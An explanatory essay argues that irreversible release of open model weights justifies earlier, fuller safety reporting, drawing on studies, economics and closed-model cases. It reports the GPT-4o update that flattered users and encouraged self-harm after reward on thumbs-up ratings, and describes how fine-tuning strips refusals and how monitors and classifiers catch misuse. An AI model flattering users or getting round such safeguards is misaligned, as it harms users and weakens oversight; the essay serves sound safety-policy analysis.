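# Why Irreversible Release of AI Model Weights Is Said to Require Fuller Safety Reporting Beforehand

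## What a developer can no longer do once weights are public

An AI model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a modern language model, that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Some developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which is irreversible because the developer cannot withdraw or change the copies other people hold. Some conclude that a developer must therefore complete and publish its safety analysis before releasing weights, but can leave part of that work until later if the model stays on its own servers. Whether this follows depends on what the developer can no longer do after release and how much other measures can make up for that.

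### Open weights, closed models and the documents that describe them

Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or an authorised host, whereas anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, compares a model to a helper that some companies let you talk to only under their supervision and others let you take home.

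The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. At the first, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the next two, people can use it through an application such as a chatbot, or send it requests from their own software. At the fourth, customers can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples, while the weights stay with the company. At the fifth, the weights can be downloaded, and the company loses control of them. The last two levels add the training data and code, first with restrictions on use and then without. Most models that the press calls "open source" stop at the fifth level. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with a restrictive licence and without the code that trained them.

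Developers describe their models in model cards and system cards. A model card covers the model's purpose, how to use it, its training data, its scores on standard tests and its safety features. A system card covers similar ground and adds the safeguards of the service around the model, such as filters and monitoring. That addition has limited value for an open-weight model, because people who download the weights have no obligation, and often no reason, to keep those safeguards.

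### Patching

When the developer of a closed model finds a fault, it changes the model on its servers and every user gets the corrected version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares this episode with the case of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model. When the paper was written, people were downloading that model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site, and OpenAI had no way to revert those copies.

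OpenAI could publish a better model, but a corrected version helps only the people who choose to install it. Bengio and colleagues make this point, as does *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open weights itself. The framework also warns that a large share of applications are built on a small number of base models, so an unrepaired flaw can appear in many products at once. The people who built those products may have good reasons not to switch. A hospital that has fine-tuned the faulty version on its own notes, for example, would have to repeat the fine-tuning and testing on the new one.

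Researchers see the permanence of downloaded weights as a benefit. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that GPT-4o existed in three dated versions at the time of writing, that the default could change with each release, and that researchers cannot assume a new version behaves like the old one. A downloaded model does not change, so other laboratories can repeat an experiment on it. The paper still advises researchers to keep their own copy, since the developer might replace the file or take it down. This is sound scientific practice, and it also means that each laboratory following the advice holds another copy the developer cannot recall.

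### Recall

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published WizardLM 2, an open-weight language model, and deleted it a few hours later. They had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, citing The Information. By then, several people had downloaded the model and reuploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft could not recall the model even though it noticed its own mistake and acted the same day. The article records no harm from the copies, and missing a toxicity test is much less serious than missing a test for help with weapons. Meta had already lost control of a model in 2023, when the weights of its first LLaMA, intended for approved researchers, leaked.

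Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from the main hosting sites significantly hinders casual malicious users, who may not know where else to look. A motivated person can still find a copy that someone has rehosted or kept on a private disk. Tse and colleagues therefore describe the choice as one-way, since a company can release a closed model's weights at any later date but can never undo the release.

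The developer of a closed model can recall it only as long as nobody steals the weights. Thieves could strip the safeguards from a stolen model just as they could from a published one. Bengio and colleagues doubt that current data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers, though they knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

### Safeguarding the model again

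Much of a closed model's protection comes from measures outside the model itself. The company filters what users type and what the model returns, monitors for patterns of abuse, checks who its customers are and closes accounts. CBS News reports that Anthropic discovered people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, then used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. Every step depended on Anthropic seeing the traffic, and a developer receives no traffic from someone who runs downloaded weights on private hardware.

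Some developers publish a filter together with the weights. The UK AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, notes in its 2025 post *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that users can trivially switch such filters off. It still recommends them because they prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misuse and give honest companies something to build on.

Released weights retain the effects of training, including the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but researchers have repeatedly found that a small amount of further training undoes those refusals. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can also weaken them unintentionally. Users can also download models that others have already altered. Casper and colleagues count thousands of published text models altered specifically to disable safeguards,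 and CBS News found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face under a single search term for such versions. Casper and colleagues also report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

The largest models are a partial exception. Running and retraining them takes expertise and expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. They add that this protection could fail if one capable team strips the safeguards and publishes the result for everyone else to download.

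Closed models have weak defences too. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, and Tse and colleagues concede that customers have overridden the guardrails of hosted models through commercial fine-tuning services. The comparison therefore depends more on what the developer can do after a safeguard fails than on how often it fails. The operator of a closed service can add a filter or shut an account, whereas the publisher of open weights is left to improve its next model, if it learns of the problem.

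### Filtering the training data

If later training can undo a refusal, developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. The most detailed public test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (small by current standards), on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. They trained one model on the whole dataset and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others.

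Their filter had two stages. The first used a keyword list to flag every document with at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the main training data. The strictest version of the experiment removed all of those documents. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final phase of training and restored those it scored as harmless. The classifier increased the computation needed for training by less than 1%.

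The team used a public multiple-choice biology test as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46% on it by always picking the longest answer, while random guessing would score 25%. So the team removed the questions that other models could answer correctly from the options alone, and built a second version that never shows the options together. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one on these harder versions, and about the same on tests of unrelated abilities.

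O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, which is the test that matters for open weights. They used up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after the main training. Harmless fine-tuning made no difference to the filtered models, but it quickly eroded the protection from circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

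Filtering does not stop a model from using knowledge that someone supplies later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking helped here, which suggested combining the two methods, but no combination withstood further training and supplied text together. The researchers find some reassurance in the fact that if a search finds the information that easily, a person could have found it without the model. They also observe that the developer of a closed model could make use of this weakness by keeping the sensitive material in a separate database and opening it only to trusted customers. A developer who has published the weights cannot control access in this way.

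It is uncertain how far the finding applies to real releases. The models were text-only, had no training as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size. The method seems to work for precise knowledge but only poorly for general tendencies such as toxic language, and nobody yet knows whether it can separate offensive hacking from defensive security work that draws on the same skills. Casper and colleagues also point to gpt-oss, where filtering proved ineffective. They suspect that implementation details matter a great deal but cannot check, because model cards often omit how much data a developer removed or how much computing power it used for filtering.

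Ten thousand steps is a record, but the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They put more hope in the scarcity of good training data, since the public test and its accompanying datasets cost over $200,000 to make. That may be right for biology, but Casper and colleagues, two of whom led the filtering study, leave open whether a shortage of data would hold back a determined attacker.

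### Where research on tamper resistance stands

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems: three in choosing training data, three in training methods that resist tampering, four in testing models after tampering, three in staged release (widening access step by step), and three in tracing models once they are in circulation. More importantly, they document a gap between claims and tests. Inventors of defences often report that their models survive thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile training, but when other researchers attack the same defences, the best hold for around several hundred steps. Defences that survive repeated rounds tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for systematically attacking open-weight models, similarly found that current defences of this kind are largely unsuccessful.

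Data filtering remains the strongest candidate. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) addresses the problem that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that discards whole documents also removes good data. The UK AI Security Institute rates the choice of training data as one of the two most important techniques for open weights. Its staff worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so the rating is hardly independent confirmation, although the institute also cites similar results from Anthropic. The institute's other priority is the full-access audit, in which testers get the weights and estimate the worst that a capable attacker could do with them. An audit helps the developer decide whether to release the model but doesn't make it safer.

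Few developers report having done this work. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families from 2025, one from each organisation. Six developers mentioned choosing training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. One, the developer of gpt-oss, reported tests of how the model behaves after hostile fine-tuning. None mentioned staged release, a means of tracing copies or training against tampering. As the researchers note, an omission from these documents does not prove that the developer did nothing, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

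### What remains possible after release

The developer can still publish a safer version and stop offering the old one. The UK AI Security Institute recommends doing both, reasoning that a better replacement makes the dangerous model obsolete sooner. This should work for most honest users, who want the better model anyway, but someone who prefers the old version because of its fault has little reason to switch.

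Developers can also warn people. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, calls on model providers and open-source communities to tell users about the risks and security responsibilities that come with a downloaded model. But a developer has no central record of where the copies have gone, especially copies made from other copies, and a notice on the model's page reaches only the people who return to read it.

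Tse and colleagues regard hosting platforms, and the companies that run open-weight models for paying customers, as the natural place for the identity checks and monitoring that the developer can no longer do. Platforms can and do remove models under their terms of service, with mixed results. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes how Hugging Face took down several models that imitated the Chinese president singing but left up others that did essentially the same for Joe Biden. A platform with thousands of new uploads struggles to spot the ones that break its rules. Licence terms are also a weak point, because restrictions on the original model often go missing when somebody uploads an altered version.

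Better tracing would help, and researchers are working on watermarks inside the weights and on methods that infer which model an altered copy descends from. The UK AI Security Institute compares these to fingerprints in a criminal investigation, which are worth collecting even though an offender can avoid leaving them. It thinks the main obstacle is getting the platforms to adopt them. If a developer decides after release that a model was too dangerous to publish, the only measures available under the framework by Tse and colleagues are of this sort, and other people have to carry them out.

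## The argument from irreversibility to earlier and fuller reporting

A developer can do little once a model's weights are public, so it has to learn what it can about the model's dangers beforehand. Researchers first argued for taking more time over a release, then cited irreversibility as a reason for more careful assessment, and only recently turned to what the assessment should contain. Whether the developer must also publish the assessment is a separate question, though people often treat the two as one.

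### GPT-2 and buying time

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company had trained four versions, ranging from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters, but at first published only the smallest. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. It released the second-smallest version in May, the next in August and the largest in November.

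*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI spent those months. Four research institutions studied the larger models under special agreements. Cornell University, for example, examined how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people, and the Middlebury Institute looked at what extremists might do with the model. OpenAI also monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found discussion of misuse, which had declined by May, but nobody sharing working code. OpenAI published the first version of the report with the August model and an updated version with the largest model.

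Solaiman and colleagues justify the delay on the grounds that it gave everyone time to study the risks and adapt. They do not name irreversibility as the reason, but the method depends on it, because OpenAI would have had much less cause to hold back the largest model if it could have withdrawn it at will. They also acknowledge the method's limits. Monitoring forums reveals amateurs and people with moderate programming skills, but hardly ever a state intelligence service. And once OpenAI had described the smaller models, others could build their own. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to prove that it could. Solaiman and colleagues found it difficult to weigh harms against benefits before publication and called for principled ways of doing so.

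Later writers wanted outsiders to have a say during the delay. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, recommends independent audits during a staged release. It also proposes a neutral board to choose who gets early access, since auditors chosen by the developer may fear losing access if they report something unflattering.

Delaying release is useful only while the weights stay secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked 12 days later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which recounts the episode, says that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

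### Irreversibility as the reason for more assessment

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) recommend a more thorough risk assessment because, they write, publication has no "undo" function. They were concerned about the next generations of models and did not claim that any model then available was too dangerous to publish. They wanted developers to be willing to hold a model back if an assessment went badly.

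Under this argument, assessors should not only test for longer but also find out how easily someone could remove the safeguards and what capabilities further training could add. Red-teamers, the experts who play the attacker, therefore need permission to fine-tune the model before release. For example, the first version of Stable Diffusion had a safety filter that a user could disable by deleting one line of code, and Stability AI later turned to removing inappropriate images from the training data instead. Modifying a model is also far cheaper than creating one. Seger and colleagues estimate that the largest Llama 2 model cost Meta at least $1.7 million to train, while anyone could rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour.

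The paper adds that corrections to a published model may spread even less readily than ordinary software updates, because a safety update often removes an ability that some users want to keep.

### Stating who the attacker is

An assessor testing what an attacker could do with the weights has to decide what kind of attacker to assume. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that developers should write down this assumption before they test. Otherwise, a good result may mean only that the testers assumed a weak attacker. Zhang considers this especially urgent for open weights, since the developer has to anticipate attackers it will never be able to monitor.

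Zhang describes an attacker by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, facilities, money and time. Each has four or five levels. Money runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. One sample profile is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone for months with a university laboratory and little money. Because this person already has the knowledge, the test should measure whether the model helps with planning, and the participants should be trained scientists. Another is a criminal group of five people with decent AI skills but little knowledge of their target, so the model would mostly fill gaps in what they know. A developer that called both "moderately capable" might run the same test for both and learn little about either.

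Existing practice is uneven. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve developers as of April 2026. Magic, a small AI company, specified an attacker as skilled as a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish open weights, had made few disclosures of this kind. The taxonomy is still a proposal, and Zhang checks it against criteria for a good classification rather than by running tests with it.

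### The argument step by step

None of these works sets out the whole argument in order. Assembled from them, it runs as follows.

1. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot patch, recall or re-safeguard the copies other people hold.
2. If the model proves dangerous, this developer can therefore avert less of the harm than the developer of a closed model could.
3. Before release nobody knows for certain whether the model is dangerous, but testing can reduce the uncertainty.
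4. The less someone can correct a choice afterwards, the more they gain from learning about its consequences first.
5. Outsiders need to see the results before release, because afterwards their objections cannot stop it.

The argument's conclusion is that developers of open-weight models should complete and publish a fuller safety analysis before release than developers of closed models, who can leave part of it until later.

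The previous section gave the evidence for premises 1 and 2, and few people dispute premise 3 in its modest form. Premise 4 comes from economics. Premise 5 is the most open to challenge, because it alone has to justify publishing the analysis rather than only doing it.

### Irreversible choices under uncertainty

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the development of wild land, which permanently destroys something of unknown value. They found that if people may learn more later, preservation is worth more than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits suggests, because an owner who preserves the land can still develop it after learning more. The economist Claude Henry published related work in the same year.

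The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates this with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. The income from crops is certain, but the value of the forest might turn out high or low. An owner who waits one period learns which it is before deciding. If the value is high, keeping the forest yields 320 and clearing it yields 140, so the owner keeps it. If the value is low, keeping it yields 60 and clearing it yields 140, so the owner clears it. Quasi-option value is the expected gain from being able to wait and learn, compared with the best choice available today.

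The argument doesn't depend on the owner being risk-averse, because it uses ordinary expected values. It does require uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, and the OECD chapter points out that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty will never be resolved. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If he is right, a developer can reduce its uncertainty but never remove it, and at some point waiting longer brings little benefit.

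The effect need not be large. One study of forests in Costa Rica, cited in the OECD chapter, found that the gain from waiting affected the decision considerably less than ordinary questions about the forest's value. The same could be true of AI, where people disagree far more about how much harm a model could do than about whether its developer can recall it.

Each month of waiting also deprives users of some benefit, so a developer needs to know the net value of waiting. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the net value of preserving from the value of learning once someone has decided to preserve. A limited trial can sometimes supply the information sooner. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies deciding whether to adopt AI, finds that greater uncertainty around the same average raises the value of waiting and of a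 limited pilot, but leaves the value of immediate deployment unchanged. For a developer, the natural pilot is a hosted service that it can still switch off.

### An illustrative example

The numbers below are invented to show how the argument works, and they are not estimates for any real model. Let B be the benefit of releasing a model and L the harm if the model is dangerous and nobody intervenes. Let s be the share of that harm that later action cannot avert, and p the chance that the model is dangerous. The expected harm is p × L × s, so release pays only if

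p < B / (L × s).

Suppose B = 10 and L = 1,000. If the developer can avert none of the harm once the weights are open, then s = 1 and the limit on p is 1%. If the developer can avert nine-tenths of the harm from a closed model by patching it or shutting it down, then s = 0.1 and the limit is 10%. If experience with similar models suggests a 2% chance of danger, the developer may release the closed model untested, but not the open one.

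Out of 1,000 such models, 20 are dangerous. If a test never raises a false alarm and catches 80% of the dangerous models, it stops 16 and lets 4 through along with the 980 harmless ones. A model that passes then has a 4 in 984 chance of being dangerous, or 0.41%. That is below 1%, so the developer can publish the weights. If the test catches only 40%, it lets 12 through, and the chance rises to 12 in 992, or 1.21%. The developer should then hold the weights back even though the model passed. The test has to catch slightly more than half of dangerous models before a pass can justify open release.

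The table shows the expected value of the best decision in each case, before subtracting the cost of the test.

| | Open weights (s = 1) | Closed model (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 (withhold) | 8 (release) |
| Test that catches 80% | 5.84 (release if it passes) | 9.44 (release if it passes) |
| Test that catches 40% | 0 (withhold even if it passes) | 8.72 (release if it passes) |

The good test adds 5.84 for open weights and only 1.44 for the closed model, which illustrates premise 4. Because the test still adds value for the closed model, its developer should also test before release, and may leave that work until later only if the losses from the test and the delay exceed 1.44. The weak test is an exception to premise 4. It helps the closed developer a little but doesn't help the open developer, because no result it can give would make open release worthwhile.

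The closed model's limit depends heavily on s. If a closed model could help someone cause a disaster before the company noticed, or if thieves took the weights, s would be much higher than 0.1. At s = 0.5 the closed model's limit falls to 2%, and at s = 1 it is the same as for open weights. The limit for open weights could also change, because hosting platforms can remove copies and the public can prepare defences. If such measures averted a fifth of the harm, the limit would rise to 1.25%, and a model that passed the weak test would barely qualify. The limits for open and closed models therefore differ most for harms that build up slowly enough for a company to notice and respond.

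### From analysis to publication

The formula has no term for publishing test results, so a developer that tested its model well and kept the results private would make just as good a decision about releasing the weights as one that published the results. Irreversibility alone shows that the analysis must come early, but not that anyone else must read it. The recommendation by Seger and colleagues is mostly about assessment. Where they discuss rules, they suggest that governments could require developers to report dangerous capabilities and give official auditors access before release, both of which a developer could do in confidence.

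So premise 5 needs separate reasons. One is that other people take over the safeguards once the weights are released. Customers of a closed model can rely to some extent on its developer's filters and monitoring, but a company that builds a product on downloaded weights has to choose its own protections. To choose well, it needs to know which dangers the developer tested for, what the developer removed from the training data, and how easily the model's refusals can be undone. This reason is especially strong for open weights, and a report on the day of release would meet the need.

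Earlier reporting also lets outsiders object while an objection can still affect the release. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published capable models without presenting evaluations comparable to a rival's. The companies may have had good grounds for thinking the models safe, but outsiders could only take their word for it. A report published with the weights comes too late to stop the release. Objectors need the report some weeks earlier, and they need someone at the company, or with authority over it, who has to answer them. A neutral board of the kind proposed in 2021 could provide much of this without any publication, if people trusted it.

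The best reason for earlier and fuller reporting may be the developer's own incentives. The formula counts harm to everyone, but a company may count only the part it expects to bear. If the company in the example expects to bear a tenth of the harm and enjoy all of the benefit, the chance of danger it will accept for open weights rises from 1% to 10%, and it will release an untested model with a 2% chance of danger. Seger and colleagues worry about this and about companies picking friendly assessors. Publication lets other people check whether the developer used the right limit and a serious test. Zhang would go further and have developers publicly register the imagined attacker before the results are known, as some economists do with their experiments, so that a developer cannot choose a convenient attacker afterwards.

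Companies may be least inclined to publish when it matters most. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a firm that makes many small, reversible changes to its products and a few that are harder to reverse. The model predicts that the firm will publish less, including fewer evaluation results, just before one of the harder-to-reverse changes. The prediction is theoretical, and a critic could reply that a company that publishes little may simply be busy testing. Still, it is some reason not to assume that companies will report early without outside pressure.

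The incentive problem also exists for closed models, though, so it supports publishing safety assessments in general. Publishing before release is more urgent for open weights because a critic who finds a bad assessment of a closed model after launch can still get the company to act on it, while released weights cannot be recalled.

### What publication costs

The most obvious drawback of requiring fuller reporting before release is delay. While OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, people were already using the smaller ones to complete code, correct grammar and write poetry, and better models would have served them better. Delay can also fail to protect anyone if a rival publishes an equivalent model in the meantime. This is part of the marginal-risk reply, which holds that only the danger a release adds should count. The OECD chapter makes a related point about climate policy,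 noting that warming continues while governments wait for better science.

A good report can also be hazardous. If testers find a cheap way to make a model competent at helping with weapons work, publishing the full method would help the people they worry about. Seger and colleagues withheld details of flaws in Stable Diffusion's filter because they thought publishing them would be irresponsible. Zhang would redact such details from the public registry, but acknowledges that secrecy makes it harder for others to check the quality of a test. A sensible compromise is to publish a description of the imagined attacker, the effort spent and the conclusion, and to show the method only to auditors, although the public would then have to trust the auditors about the method, which matters most.

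The burden on small developers is harder to judge. OpenAI negotiated extensively to reach agreements with its GPT-2 partners, and Zhang proposes an audit for every frontier release, modeled on the ISO 9001 standard for quality management. A university laboratory could not afford much of this. Seger and colleagues also warn that large companies might use safety concerns as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors. The example suggests that an expensive test is not worth running on a small model with only a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, because the good test then adds about 0.8 to the value of releasing the weights, compared with 5.84 when the chance was 2%. Özcan and colleagues, for different reasons, similarly want conditions that become stricter as models become more capable. But a developer can hardly tell which models are weak enough to be exempt without some testing.

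### Earlier, longer or different

People who call for "fuller" reporting may want a report that comes sooner, contains more, or covers different things. The argument from irreversibility supports some of these better than others.

The argument from irreversibility is strongest on the timing of the analysis, because results that arrive after the weights are public cannot change the decision to release them. A report published on the day of release can still help people who will build on the model, but those who might object to the release need it some weeks earlier.

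The case for longer reports is weak. In the example, the important number is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and fifty more pages of scores on standard benchmarks may not change it. Detail helps readers when it lets them judge the test, by stating who the imagined attacker was, how much time and money the testers had, and what they failed to try.

The case for requiring different content is much stronger. A closed developer can reasonably test a model with its filters in place, because customers will use it that way. An open-weight developer has to assume that someone will remove the filters and retrain the model. It therefore needs adversarial fine-tuning, in which testers train the model further to estimate what a capable attacker could get out of it. Zhang proposes matching the effort to the attacker, using clever prompts to simulate a beginner and retraining to simulate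 an expert. Casper and colleagues found that developers rarely report such tests, so requiring them to do so would change what most of them publish, even if their reports grew no longer.

It would also affect companies that offer a model as a service and later decide to publish its weights. Seger and colleagues caution that a model that behaves safely in closed tests may not do so once the public has the weights. A developer would therefore still have to do this part of the assessment, even after running the model as a service for a year without trouble.

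## What closed developers have settled after launch

If the argument from irreversibility is right, the developer of a closed model can leave part of its safety analysis until after launch. Anthropic and OpenAI have launched models before deciding how dangerous they were, and Google launched one before publishing an account of its tests. OpenAI has also had to withdraw an update because of a fault its tests missed, though it had not deliberately left that problem until after launch.

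### Launching before the verdict

Anthropic's safety policy sets capability thresholds and requires stronger protections for any model that reaches one, or that the company cannot yet confirm is far enough below it. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under its stronger protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), before determining whether the model needed them. It was still unsure how much the model could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-3 with its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It continued testing Opus 4 and said it might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to fall below the threshold.

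Before launch, Anthropic ruled out the need for protections beyond ASL-3. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun preparing the ASL-3 measures before any model required them. These include classifiers, small AI models that read prompts and answers in real time and block help with weapons. When someone finds a way past a classifier, Anthropic can generate similar attacks and train a new classifier on them.

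OpenAI did something similar in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks. Under the company's policy, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the model met this threshold but treated it as "High" anyway. OpenAI's earlier models had come close, and the company reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model past the threshold.

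The test results were mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, asked ChatGPT agent ten hard questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. In another test, people without a biology background took quizzes on two biological agents, once with ordinary search engines and once with ChatGPT agent. Average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one quiz and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect and found none, but a study of that size could easily miss a smaller one.

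The next model did not settle the question either, and OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" on the same precautionary grounds. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the classification of ChatGPT agent as a significant step. OpenAI had put off the verdict on the agent but had already done a great deal of testing. It reported this work in the agent's system card on the day of the launch, so readers learned that the question was open and what the company had done in the meantime.

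### Why the precaution needs a closed model

OpenAI could postpone the verdict because it did not rely on the model's own refusals alone. On a set of difficult prompts from testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, the model by itself gave a safe response 87.9% of the time. OpenAI dealt with the rest partly through two automated monitors. The first picked out conversations about biology, and the second judged whether the user could safely see the answers in them. On deliberately hard examples, the second monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous material. OpenAI also scanned conversations for suspicious users and banned them.

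None of these measures protects downloaded weights, so a developer who is unsure whether an open-weight model counts as "High" cannot release it under stronger safeguards while it finds out. It can withhold the weights, or test until it is confident enough to decide, as OpenAI did before publishing gpt-oss the following month. Filtering the training data comes closest to a lasting precaution, but the developer has to choose it before training.

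Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without comprehensive protections, even though the company was not certain the model was dangerous. By that standard, publishing its weights would have been irresponsible too, because most of those protections ran on OpenAI's servers.

### Starting strict and loosening later

A closed developer can also begin with crude safeguards and refine them once people are using the model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both products use the same underlying model. Anthropic can apply different safeguards for the public and for selected partners because it controls the systems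 around the model. If it published the weights, everyone would have the model underlying both products.

Anthropic's tests found that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, so the company launched it with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. This included questions from people asking about their lab results or studying for a biology course. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and promised to refine them. It then rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, which Anthropic published on 7 August 2026, reports that the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model in the company's tests. Questions from professional virologists and drug developers remained blocked.

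The company says the alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months. This is probably the best argument for letting closed developers finish some work after launch, because programmers and writers got a useful model sooner, while the unfinished work mainly affected people with harmless biology questions. Anthropic loosened its safeguards again in September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the new cybersecurity safeguards wrongly blocked 60% fewer requests, partly because the company now let users search for software vulnerabilities, but not write attacks that exploit them.

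A developer's ability to change a model remotely can also work against users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported a day after the launch that Anthropic was reversing hidden limits on what the model could do. AI researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic could correct the decision quickly, but customers of a closed service depend on the developer to tell them about such limits, which is a reason to want prompt documentation of closed models too.

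### Undoing the GPT-4o update

OpenAI reversed its flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 within a few days. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

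The fault came from training. OpenAI had begun to reward the model for responses that users gave a thumbs-up, and people often like being agreed with. The company thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI tested the update before release with automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users, and the results of both looked good. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery among its release checks and decided to trust the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. It also admitted that it had expected the update to be subtle, had not announced it in advance and had put too little in the release notes.

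OpenAI failed to find this problem before launch, so the case gives little support to the idea that closed developers can plan to test later. It also shows that reporting every test result may not be enough for developers of open weights. If OpenAI had published the updated weights with all of its test results, the report would have been timely and reassuring but would have missed the fault. A fuller report that included the testers' doubts might have helped. Without one, the fault would have come to light only after other people had copies of the weights. A trial of the model as a hosted service would have been more likely to reveal it in time.

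### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 became available, the US government issued Anthropic an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as an escalation in the government's use of export controls on AI.

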